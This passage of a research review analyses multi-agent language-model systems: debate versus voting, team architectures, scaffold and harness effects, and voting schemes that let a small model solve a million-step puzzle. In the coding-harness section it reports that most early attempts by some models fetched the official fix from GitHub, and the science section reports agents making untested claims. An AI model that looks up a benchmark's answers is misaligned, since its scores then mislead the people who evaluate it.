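If the agents being read are also right with probability p, the average value of c is np, and the average new belief is (pS + np) ÷ (S + n) = p. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*. In symbols, where p with the subscripts i and t is agent i's belief in the right answer after round t, and α stands for the contents of the urns,

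E[pᵢ,ₜ | αₜ₋₁] = pᵢ,ₜ₋₁

The full model allows fractions of a ball. An agent first draws a set of probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way of describing uncertainty about proportions, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over these draws, the probability of each answer equals its share of the balls.

The theorem assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies of a model that all read each other meet this symmetry condition. An agent that reads better-informed agents does not, and its expected belief rises. The theorem also makes the less obvious assumption that agents only count answers, so a careful proof of the right answer and a bad guess each add one ball in this model.

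The theorem covers the average agent's accuracy but not the accuracy of the final vote, which gets slightly worse in the urn example. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time reach 68.3% accuracy by majority vote. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have added the same balls and now tend to be right or wrong together, so their vote is right only 67.5% of the time. If they gave their original beliefs a tenth as much weight, the vote's accuracy would fall to 64.6%.

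The model predicts that agents' average accuracy will stay level during a debate, and Choi and colleagues found that it nearly did. They also tried to bias debates towards right answers. When the software stopped agents from changing right answers, five rounds of debate among Qwen agents scored 83% instead of 71%. This requires knowing the answers in advance, so it shows only how much agents lose by giving up right answers. A practical version, which pulled agents towards the previous round's majority, averaged 76.3% at best, slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%.

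### Agents that weigh arguments

Another theorem from the same year appears to contradict this one. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), agents are uncertain how to interpret a question and treat each response as strong or weak evidence for one interpretation or another. This drops the assumption that every answer counts equally.

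Suppose an agent considers two interpretations equally likely. It then reads three wrong answers, each 1.2 times as likely under the wrong interpretation as under the right one, and two right answers, each three times as likely under the right interpretation. The odds in favour of the right interpretation become

(3 × 3) ÷ (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2) = 5.2 to 1

The agent is now 84% confident in the right interpretation, although it has read more wrong answers than right ones. An agent in the urn model that started at 50% would now be less than 50% confident in that interpretation.

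Hu and colleagues prove that the debate's final answer is more accurate than a vote on the first answers under these main conditions:

- The right interpretation leads to the right answer more often than any other interpretation does.
- The question is more likely to arise under the right interpretation, and no agent has ruled any interpretation out.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
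- At least one first response fits the right interpretation better than any other.

The independence condition is doubtful for models that share so many errors, and Hu and colleagues concede that it may fail when agents copy each other or share strong biases. The same calculation would also lead an agent away from a correct majority if it instead read three right answers with weak arguments and two wrong answers with strong ones. Debate is more accurate than voting only if it overturns correct majorities less often than it corrects wrong ones, and none of the listed conditions clearly guarantees this. In experiments, Hu and colleagues did find that debate was more accurate than majority voting across several benchmarks.

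The two theorems don't conflict. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that they describe different situations. Debate is neutral when similar agents give each other's responses equal weight, but it can correct mistakes when some responses carry a stronger signal than others. Whether language models can tell strong arguments from weak ones is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on their training.

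### Confidence and varied first answers

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes two parts of the urn model. First, agents state their confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers add more balls. For example, if right answers add two balls each and wrong ones add one, a round with three right answers and two wrong ones takes an agent from six right balls out of ten (60%) to 12 out of 18 (67%). With this change, belief in the right answer rises on average if confident answers are more often right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained the agents to state their confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence.

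The second change affects only the first answers. The software samples ten answers and starts the debate with the five most varied, so the right answer is more likely to be among them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues prove that this helps if debates with more distinct first answers are at least as likely to succeed. That condition can fail for agents that only count answers. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are all different. The five most varied include only one right answer, and an agent's probability for the right answer would fall from 60% to 7/15, or 47%. Varied answers are useful to agents that can recognise a good one, as in Hu and colleagues' model.

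The table gives a simple average of the eight benchmark scores they report.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Debate with both | 75.1% | 70.6% |

With both changes, debate beat the vote by about 2.5 points for each model. But the debate with varied first answers began with ten samples and the vote had five, so part of the gain could come from the extra samples, and another part from the training. When the researchers trained agents to combine answers without rewarding accurate confidence, the debate with varied first answers scored 73.1% and 69.3%. Confidence therefore seems to add one or two points of its own. A vote among the trained agents would show how much debate adds to the training.

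### Models trained to criticise

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, include that comparison. They trained models on pairs of their own solutions to a mathematics problem, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded them for reaching the right answer after reading both. In their version of the urn model, an agent adds balls for the answers it reads and also for its own private criticism of them. This drops the assumption that agents only count. The expected belief becomes

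new belief = old belief + δ ÷ (S + C)

where S is the number of balls already in the urn and C is the number added in a round. δ measures how much more the agent's criticism favours the right answer than its old belief did. If criticism is no better than the old belief, δ is zero and the martingale returns.

As the urn fills, each further round of debate helps less. The agents also read more of the same material each round, and their errors become more alike, which reduces the effective number of votes. These two effects would explain why accuracy in the experiments often rose in early rounds and then fell.

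In the main experiment, five agents answered, debated for one round and voted again. The figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Model | Training | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With debates | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | With debates | 54.2% | 57.7% |
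| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | With debates | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate changed the ordinary models' scores by less than a point. It added 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points for the models trained with debates. The same trained agents cast both votes, so better individual problem-solving can't explain those gains. In the two-by-two formula, debate and the ability to criticise are complements. The size of the gains is less certain, because two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as a set of 500.

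### Debating only when unsure

Yoa and colleagues make the debate asymmetric by having one model, the leader, receive feedback from the others. The leader first answers alone, and the software checks the probability the leader assigned to each word of its answer. If these probabilities are high, the process stops. Otherwise the leader reads a critic's objections and revises its answer, and it can then consult a supporter and an expert. The helpers never have to revise their own answers, so a persuasive mistake can mislead only the leader.

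On 500 mathematics problems, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Ordinary debate among three | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Leader with helpers | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The leader's advantage over the vote amounts to four problems, and three repeats with the helpers in random order averaged 86.9%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the advantage on the same problems was 0.4 points. The strongest result is that the leader matched the vote with about a fifth of the tokens. Ordinary debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote and did worse than one agent. On a harder set of problems with GPT-4.1-mini, however, debate scored 86.4%, compared with 84.7% for the vote and 86.6% for the leader.

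### The same number of answers, without discussion

Comparing a debate's final answer with a vote on the agents' first answers measures what discussion added for that group, but not whether it was a good use of the extra computation. Five agents that answer once and then revise twice produce 15 answers, so the fair comparison is a vote among 15 answers from the same model, produced without discussion. If agents are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, moving from five votes to 15 would raise accuracy from 83.7% to 95.0%. A debate could therefore gain 11 points over a five-agent vote and still be no better than the 15-answer vote.

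The larger vote is easier to beat when the voters' errors are correlated. At the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, five voters are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and 15 are equivalent to 2.32. An evaluator can't know in advance how correlated the errors will be, and so has to run the larger vote.

Liu and colleagues' best debate, with the 8B model, used ten answers per problem and averaged 61.6% across four problem sets. In a separate test of the same trained model, a vote without discussion averaged 65.0%, but it used 32 answers per problem on three of the sets and four on the other. On the set where the vote had only four answers, it scored 88.4%, compared with 88.2% for the debate. A vote among ten answers on all four sets would settle whether the discussion was worthwhile, but they don't report one.

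Comparing debate with an equal number of independent answers can still favour debate, because agents also spend tokens reading each other's answers. In Yoa and colleagues' mathematics test, ordinary debate among three agents produced at most nine answers but used as many tokens as about 16 independent ones. They tested their own method on a nearly equal token budget. Running the leader and its helpers five times and taking a vote on the results scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens per problem, compared with 86.4% for seven plain answers with 5,200. That gain of eight problems in 500 is much better evidence for discussion than a comparison with a single agent.

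## Controlled comparisons of models, scaffolds and teams

Most studies of voting and debate use questions that a model can answer in one go. Three larger studies look at agents that plan, use tools or coordinate over many steps. Their results can all be true, though they seem to disagree about what matters, because the studies varied different things over different ranges. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) found that replacing one agent with a team could raise the average score on a task by 81% or lower it by 70%. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in its results to the scaffold. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) found that a scaffold's planning format alone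 could lower a model's score by 32 points.

### One agent or a team

Kim and colleagues gave the same tasks, prompts and tools to a single agent and to four kinds of team:

- In an *independent* team, three agents work in parallel without communicating, and the software joins their outputs together.
- In a *centralised* team, a coordinator gives work to three other agents and combines what they return, for up to five rounds.
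- In a *decentralised* team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

They tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. All three companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 before the last two of the six benchmarks were run, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. The table gives average scores in percent.

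| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office software | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Averaged over all six tasks, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, the decentralised team 47.7% and the centralised team 46.3%. These averages hide large differences between tasks, because the choice among the three can nearly double the score on one task and halve it on another.

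A plausible explanation for the two extremes is that financial analysis is easier to divide into useful separate jobs than the Minecraft task. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft task, making a wall involves looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into a grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent did anything useful, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

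The independent team performed worst of the team types on five of the six tasks, but this is weak evidence about parallel work in general. Its software did not compare the three outputs or take a vote, and voting alone had produced most of the gains in the debate studies. The comparison lacks a team that votes without talking.

Kim and colleagues say that every system had the same reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt, but some of their other figures seem inconsistent with this. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a hybrid team took 44.3. Their success rates were almost equal, but the single agent achieved five times as many successes per token, which implies that the hybrid team used about five times as many tokens. If the teams did have more computation, their failures are stronger evidence against them, but extra searching could explain part of their gain in financial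 analysis. A single agent was limited to ten steps, while a team of three debaters had 27, with three steps each in each of three rounds. Giving the single agent 27 steps would show how much of the gain came from teamwork.

### The 45% threshold

The main result is that the single agent's own score is the best predictor of whether a team will help. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

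0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when s is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that, a team should help, and above it, a team should do no good or some harm.

Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on software repair and command-line work, with eight models on each. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of the 16 cases (94%). Their table of scores gives the same figure if "a team helps" means that the best of the four teams beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5, which repaired 65% of the software as a single agent and 70% in a decentralised team.

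Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams favours the teams. If all five systems were equally good and there were no ties, at least one team would beat the single agent 80% of the time by luck. The nine cases below the threshold, where the rule predicts that a team will win, are therefore weak evidence. The seven cases above it, where the rule predicts that no team will win, are much stronger evidence because luck would favour the teams there too. Comparing the single agent with the average team instead confirms this, since the rule is then right in all seven cases above the threshold and in six of the nine below it.

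Each score is also based on only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way. An agent that scores high by luck when working alone will look both more capable and more likely to be held back by a team, which would produce some apparent saturation even if teams had no effect.

The regression is weaker evidence than the 16 cases. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the coefficient on the single agent's score remains significant after they allow for having only six benchmarks. But that coefficient shows only that all kinds of system do better on tasks where single agents do well. The −0.236 in the formula measures whether teams help less on those tasks, and it lost significance in both of their stricter tests (p = 0.105 and p = 0.084). The 0.040 is also indistinguishable from zero, so the threshold could be some way above or below 45%. In the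 office tasks, where single agents averaged 63%, decentralised teams still did slightly better.

### From preprint to publication

The first version of the study covered 180 combinations on four benchmarks. Its regression predicted about half of the variation in scores on data not used to fit it (R² = 0.513). The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), added two benchmarks, on software repair and command-line work, and R² fell to 0.373. It rises to 0.413 if a model's capability is measured by its average score as a single agent on the six benchmarks instead of by an index of general ability.

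A regression using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, and adding everything the researchers had measured about how agents communicated, duplicated work and made errors raised it by only 0.013. A penalty for coordinating agents on tasks with many tools, one of the preprint's three main findings, shrank from −0.330 to −0.096 and was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the small number of benchmarks.

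The published abstract is suitably more cautious and describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". It also reports that the regression correctly predicts the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases. But when three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash) did web research, the regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, and it wasn't the best for any of them.

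The best-known figure from the study is also the easiest to misread. In a post for Google Research, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, wrote that independent teams amplified errors by 17.2 times and centralised teams by only 4.4. This can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks, because single agents already failed 53% of them. The figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures create. The study has a second measure that compares failures directly:

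error amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

With the average success rates, this gives 0.630 ÷ 0.534 = 1.18 for independent teams and 0.537 ÷ 0.534 = 1.01 for centralised ones. A centralised team still looks safer than an independent one, but the difference is much smaller than that between 17.2 and 4.4. Once the regression includes the other measures, those two figures also don't predict scores by themselves, but only in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.030).

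### Three models and two scaffolds in science

Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether the model or the scaffold determines how well a single agent does science. Their test suite, Corral, covers eight domains. Some involve following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which ions are in a solution or how a hidden circuit is wired. They ran more than 25,000 trials with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-4o was already old at the time, and Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.5.

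Each model ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and next action as text. In the other, it requests tools in a structured format. Both scaffolds then run the tool, add the result to the conversation and call the model again.

To explain the results, the researchers first gave the models separate test questions on each domain. They scored each model's knowledge and reasoning in that domain using *item response theory*, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task's domain and breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

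Ríos-García and colleagues describe the 41.4% as the base model's share. This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out knowledge, which also belongs to the model. In nearly every domain, raw scores also differed more between models than between scaffolds. The 1.5%, however, is the effect of swapping one loop for a very similar one. Both scaffolds had tools, for example, so the 1.5% does not include the effect of adding tools, which was by far the largest of any scaffold part in *More Is Not Always Better*.

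In a further experiment, the researchers tested a wider range of help by starting agents off with part of the transcript from an earlier successful run, which they call an extreme form of scaffolding. In predicting properties with machine learning, one or two successful steps were enough for agents to beat the usual score. In identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when the transcript contained nearly the whole solution. This supports the researchers' claim that scaffolds can't easily make up for a model's weak reasoning, at least for these three models.

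### Correct answers without scientific reasoning

An agent that guesses the right ion gets the same score as one that tests for it. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore also analysed how agents reached their answers. They labelled each step of a transcript as, for example, proposing a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or changing a belief, and linked steps that depended on each other. If an agent gathers evidence and never refers to it again, that step has no link to any later step.

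| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Agent ignores evidence it has gathered | 68% |
| Agent never changes a belief | 71% |
| Agent makes a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Agent changes a belief after a test contradicts it | 26% |
| Agent uses several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

No score based on final answers could reveal these habits. They matter most when the agent is used on problems whose answers nobody knows, because a lucky guess there looks the same as a conclusion drawn from careful tests.

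Ignoring evidence is not always a failure, though. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of transcripts from procedural tasks, where they scored best, and in 60% of those from hypothesis tasks, where they scored worst. If a simulation runs as expected, the agent may have no reason to mention every result or revise a belief, so the lower rate on hypothesis tasks is more worrying.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, also produced the labels, so the exact percentages depend on how well it recognised these patterns, including in its own transcripts. Two human experts separately annotated transcripts, and their results supported the finding that performance depends mainly on the model.

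The researchers found the same general pattern of reasoning in all three models, although the stronger models proposed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence. The stronger models succeeded more often mostly because they knew more and followed procedures more accurately. Ranking the models by score would therefore be a poor way to tell which one reasons most scientifically.

### Planning formats and networks

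In most of their experiments, Orogat and colleagues fixed the model and changed the framework, a software package for building agents. Their benchmark, MAFBench, covers nine frameworks.

The 32-point loss comes from their planning experiment, which used ten models. Each model answered questions directly, after writing a plan in a fixed format that the framework CrewAI requires, or after writing a plan in ordinary text. The table gives results for five of the models on 100 mathematics problems.

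| Model | No plan | Fixed format | Ordinary text | Plans that broke the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 24% | 37% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 48% | 76% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 60% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 93% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-20B lost 32 points when its plans had to follow a fixed format, and a small Qwen model lost about as many on commonsense questions. Orogat and colleagues attribute the losses to plans that the software could not read. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, which did almost as well with plans in ordinary text as with no plan. But GPT-4.1 never broke the format and still lost 26 points, so something else about CrewAI's planning step must also lower scores.

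The newest models in the experiment, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, never lost more than three points with the fixed format on any of three benchmarks. Planning didn't improve their scores either, and it made Opus 5 take 9 to 15 times as long. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which probably handle the format at least as well. An evaluator who tested only one model could misjudge the planning format, because it severely hurt GPT-OSS-20B's performance but mainly slowed Opus 5 down.

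CrewAI was the only framework of the nine with a built-in planning step, so the result may reflect CrewAI more than planning formats. In another experiment, the researchers asked agents in each framework "What is 2+2?" The answer took half a second without a framework and 30.6 seconds in Concordia, which simulates a shared world with a game master. Their minimal version of the same design took 0.52 seconds, so nearly all of the delay came from Concordia's implementation.

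To test communication, the researchers put up to 100 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours. They report that success in large groups falls from above 90% to below 30% when the network doesn't suit the task. The best network for one task could be the worst for another. When 50 agents had to pair off with neighbours, they scored 80% in a hierarchy and 24% when everyone could message everyone else. When all the agents had to agree on one value, only the fully connected groups did so consistently.

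The groups differed in more than their connections. The limit on rounds was

rounds = 2D + 1

where D is the number of steps between the two agents that are furthest apart. In a fully connected group D is 1, so the 50 agents that had to pair off had three rounds, while those in the hierarchy had 13. Lack of time may explain the 24%.

The floor would also be informative for agreement on one value. Suppose each agent were a simple program that starts with a number and, in every round, adopts the smallest number it has seen. In a line of five agents, D is 4, so the smallest number reaches everyone after four of the nine rounds. The round limit is long enough for information to cross any connected network, so these programs would always agree and the floor is 100%. Orogat and colleagues say that sparse networks break into clusters that cannot merge, but the simple programs would reach agreement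 in the same networks. The network made agreement harder for language models but not impossible, so the failures are partly due to the models.

Telling an agent that it was a "data scientist" or an "engineer" barely changed the data analysis programs it wrote, but giving it a data scientist's procedure to follow raised its score on one dataset from 42 to at least 96 out of 100. The model was GPT-4o mini throughout, so the gain came from the scaffold, and ultimately from whoever wrote the procedure.

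### Why a share of variance is not a share of credit

Orogat and colleagues' 32 points is the difference one change made to one model's score, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues' 1.5% is the share of variance in a set of scores that is associated with one factor. That share depends on what the researchers included in the set.

The biologist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes in 1974. Researchers were dividing the differences between people into a genetic percentage and an environmental one, and some treated the percentages as a measure of what causes a trait. According to *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*, Lewontin was replying to the geneticist Newton Morton and colleagues, a few years after Arthur Jensen's writings on race and IQ had made the subject controversial. *Diversity and its causes* quotes Lewontin's objection that the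 percentages depend on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". For example, genes account for nearly all the differences in height when varied seeds grow in identical soil, but for none of them when identical seeds grow in varied soil, even though the biology of growth is the same in both cases.

The same thing happens with agents. In this invented example, scaffold Y always scores 4 points higher than scaffold X, and scaffold Z always scores 32 points lower than X.

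| Model | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Scaffold Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 44 | 8 |
| Medium | 60 | 64 | 28 |
| Large | 80 | 84 | 48 |

Suppose one evaluator tests all three models in scaffolds X and Y. The models' averages are 20 points apart, so their variance is (20² + 0² + 20²) ÷ 3 = 267. The two scaffolds' averages are each 2 points from the middle, so their variance is 2² = 4. The scaffold's share of the total variance is 4 ÷ 271, or 1.5%. A second evaluator adds Z, which raises the variance between scaffolds to 260 and their share to 49%. A third tests only the medium model, so there is no variance between models and the scaffold's share is 100%.

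All three evaluators calculated correctly, and they would agree about what happens when someone replaces X with Z. Lewontin thought researchers should look for this kind of knowledge about what each genotype does in each environment. The equivalent for agents is the full table of scores.

Orogat and colleagues' planning experiment shows that the two kinds of figure can also diverge in real data. It tested ten models on mathematics, each with no plan and with the fixed format. The format lowered the average score from 62% to 52%, and one model's score fell by 32 points. Yet differences between models account for 95% of the variance in the 20 scores, the format for 2% and the interaction between them for 3%, because scores without a plan already ranged from 9% to 95%. Analysed this way, MAFBench's results are consistent with Corral's.

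The choice of scaffolds affects the range of scores as well as shares. When Orogat and colleagues tested memory, scores for one model ran from 6.1 to 23.8 depending on the framework and its settings. The 6.1 came from a framework that could retain very little of the earlier conversation. Without that setting, the lowest score would have been 12.5. The spread therefore depends on how poor a setting the researchers include.

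Interactions cause a further problem that choosing a different range cannot solve. If a format lowers GPT-OSS-20B's score by 32 points and leaves Opus 5's unchanged, the format has no single effect that a percentage could describe. In Kim and colleagues' results, large gains on one task and large losses on another likewise almost cancel out in the average.

### Coding agents in different scaffolds

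Several comparisons from the second half of 2026 test coding agents in scaffolds that programmers use in their work. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the same model in the same scaffold a second time to measure how much the results varied between identical runs, a control that earlier studies had left out.

They tested seven models in three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. On 45 hard software repairs, the outcome changed for 13% of tasks when they repeated a run, 13% when they changed the scaffold, and 26% when they changed the model. They then ran four of the models on about 450 easier repairs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged where they ran a model-scaffold combination twice.

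| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

The scaffold accounts for about 2% of the variance in this table too. The one large effect is on Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the length limit and OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, by contrast, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points in two runs. A programmer who chose a scaffold based on one model's results could easily choose the wrong one for another model.

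Liu and Han's control casts doubt on many smaller claims. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points between two scaffolds would be statistically significant only about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, they could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent was significantly worse than OpenCode in one of their runs, but the difference was not significant when they combined that run with an earlier one.

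Other studies have found much larger gaps, some of which reflect how well researchers connected a scaffold to the test. Liu and Han cite a benchmark in which five scaffolds for the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han also found a much bigger effect from web access in their own early runs, where 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.

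Scaffolds matter more when resources are tight. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) modified a scaffold to shorten the results of old tool calls in long conversations and to step in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. When the model could see only about 20,000 tokens, it completed 72 of 169 repairs with these changes and 43 without them. According to *Harness or Model?* (2026), the same changes did almost nothing when the model could see much more. Testing only with a large context window would have missed a feature that is very useful on a cheap or small model.

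Strong models also seem to need fewer tools. Liu and Han report that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that capable models did as well with only a command line as with a full set of tools, and at lower cost. In Liu and Han's own tests, removing either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line changed Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks by at most one task. But they removed only one at a time, and a model that loses one way of editing files can use the other, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 could do without both.

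A scaffold can also change how an agent fails without changing how often. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. In one scaffold, both models tended to fail through bad reasoning; in another, through poor checking or too many turns; and in OpenCode, by idling until time ran out. A pass rate counts all of these failures the same, but the difference would matter to someone supervising the agent.

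The most consistent differences were in cost, but these too depended on the model. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent nevertheless used the most tokens with one DeepSeek model, because the model took more steps and the scaffold never shortened the conversation. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code's results were not detectably better.

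## Repeated attempts with voting or a proof checker

The scaffolds that Liu and Han compared usually moved a strong model's score by only a few points. Rules that let agents attempt the same task many times and keep only the results that pass a test can have a much larger effect. The test can be agreement between the attempts, as in a vote, or a program that checks each attempt.

### A million moves without a mistake

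In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and 1,048,575 for 20.

Language models that write out all the moves themselves usually succeed with up to five or six disks and then fail almost every time. One wrong move spoils the whole list, so even a very low error rate is fatal in a long one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, nevertheless got GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, through the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. Their system handles each move as follows:

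1. The software shows an agent the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. Other agents get the same prompt and answer independently.
3. The software throws away any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
4. It keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

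Every agent is a fresh call to the same model. Dividing the puzzle into single moves determines what each agent sees, so it is part of the scaffold. The vote combines the agents' answers, so it is an institution.

### The chance that the right answer wins

Suppose the votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and there is only one possible wrong answer. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer ahead by k and contains j wrong votes, it must contain j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, which has probability (1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏpʲ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever j is.

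Every winning sequence for the right answer has such a twin, so the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. Written as a probability,

chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Requiring the winner to lead by k votes therefore raises the odds of a correct move to the power of k. If each vote is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 with a single vote and 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1, with a required lead of three. The chance of a perfect run is the probability of getting one move right, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

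| Lead required (k) | Odds on each move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 adds about one vote per move, or a third more computation, and nearly triples the chance of success. Longer puzzles need only slightly larger leads, because each extra vote of lead makes errors 99 times rarer. A 64-disk puzzle takes about 18 billion billion moves, and a lead of 11 would give a better than 95% chance of finishing it without an error.

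GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than the model in this example. Meyerson and colleagues report error rates of around one in a thousand for its shorter answers. At that rate, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 mistakes, while requiring a lead of three votes would produce a run with no mistakes 99.9% of the time. They used k = 3, the smallest lead that met their target of 95%.

Voting and small steps are complements in this system, because the vote would be nearly useless if the task weren't divided into single moves. If an agent that gets a single move right 99% of the time had to write 1,000 moves at once, it would produce an entirely correct list about once in 23,000 attempts. The software would have to collect an enormous number of lists before any two matched.

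### What the designers supplied

The designers divided the task into single moves and wrote the strategy into every prompt. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. At each step, the model had to read the position, apply this rule and write down the new position correctly.

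Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the plan to separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to think of one. They add that this is the plan language models most often suggest when they aren't given one. The model could probably have come up with the plan itself, though the experiment doesn't test that.

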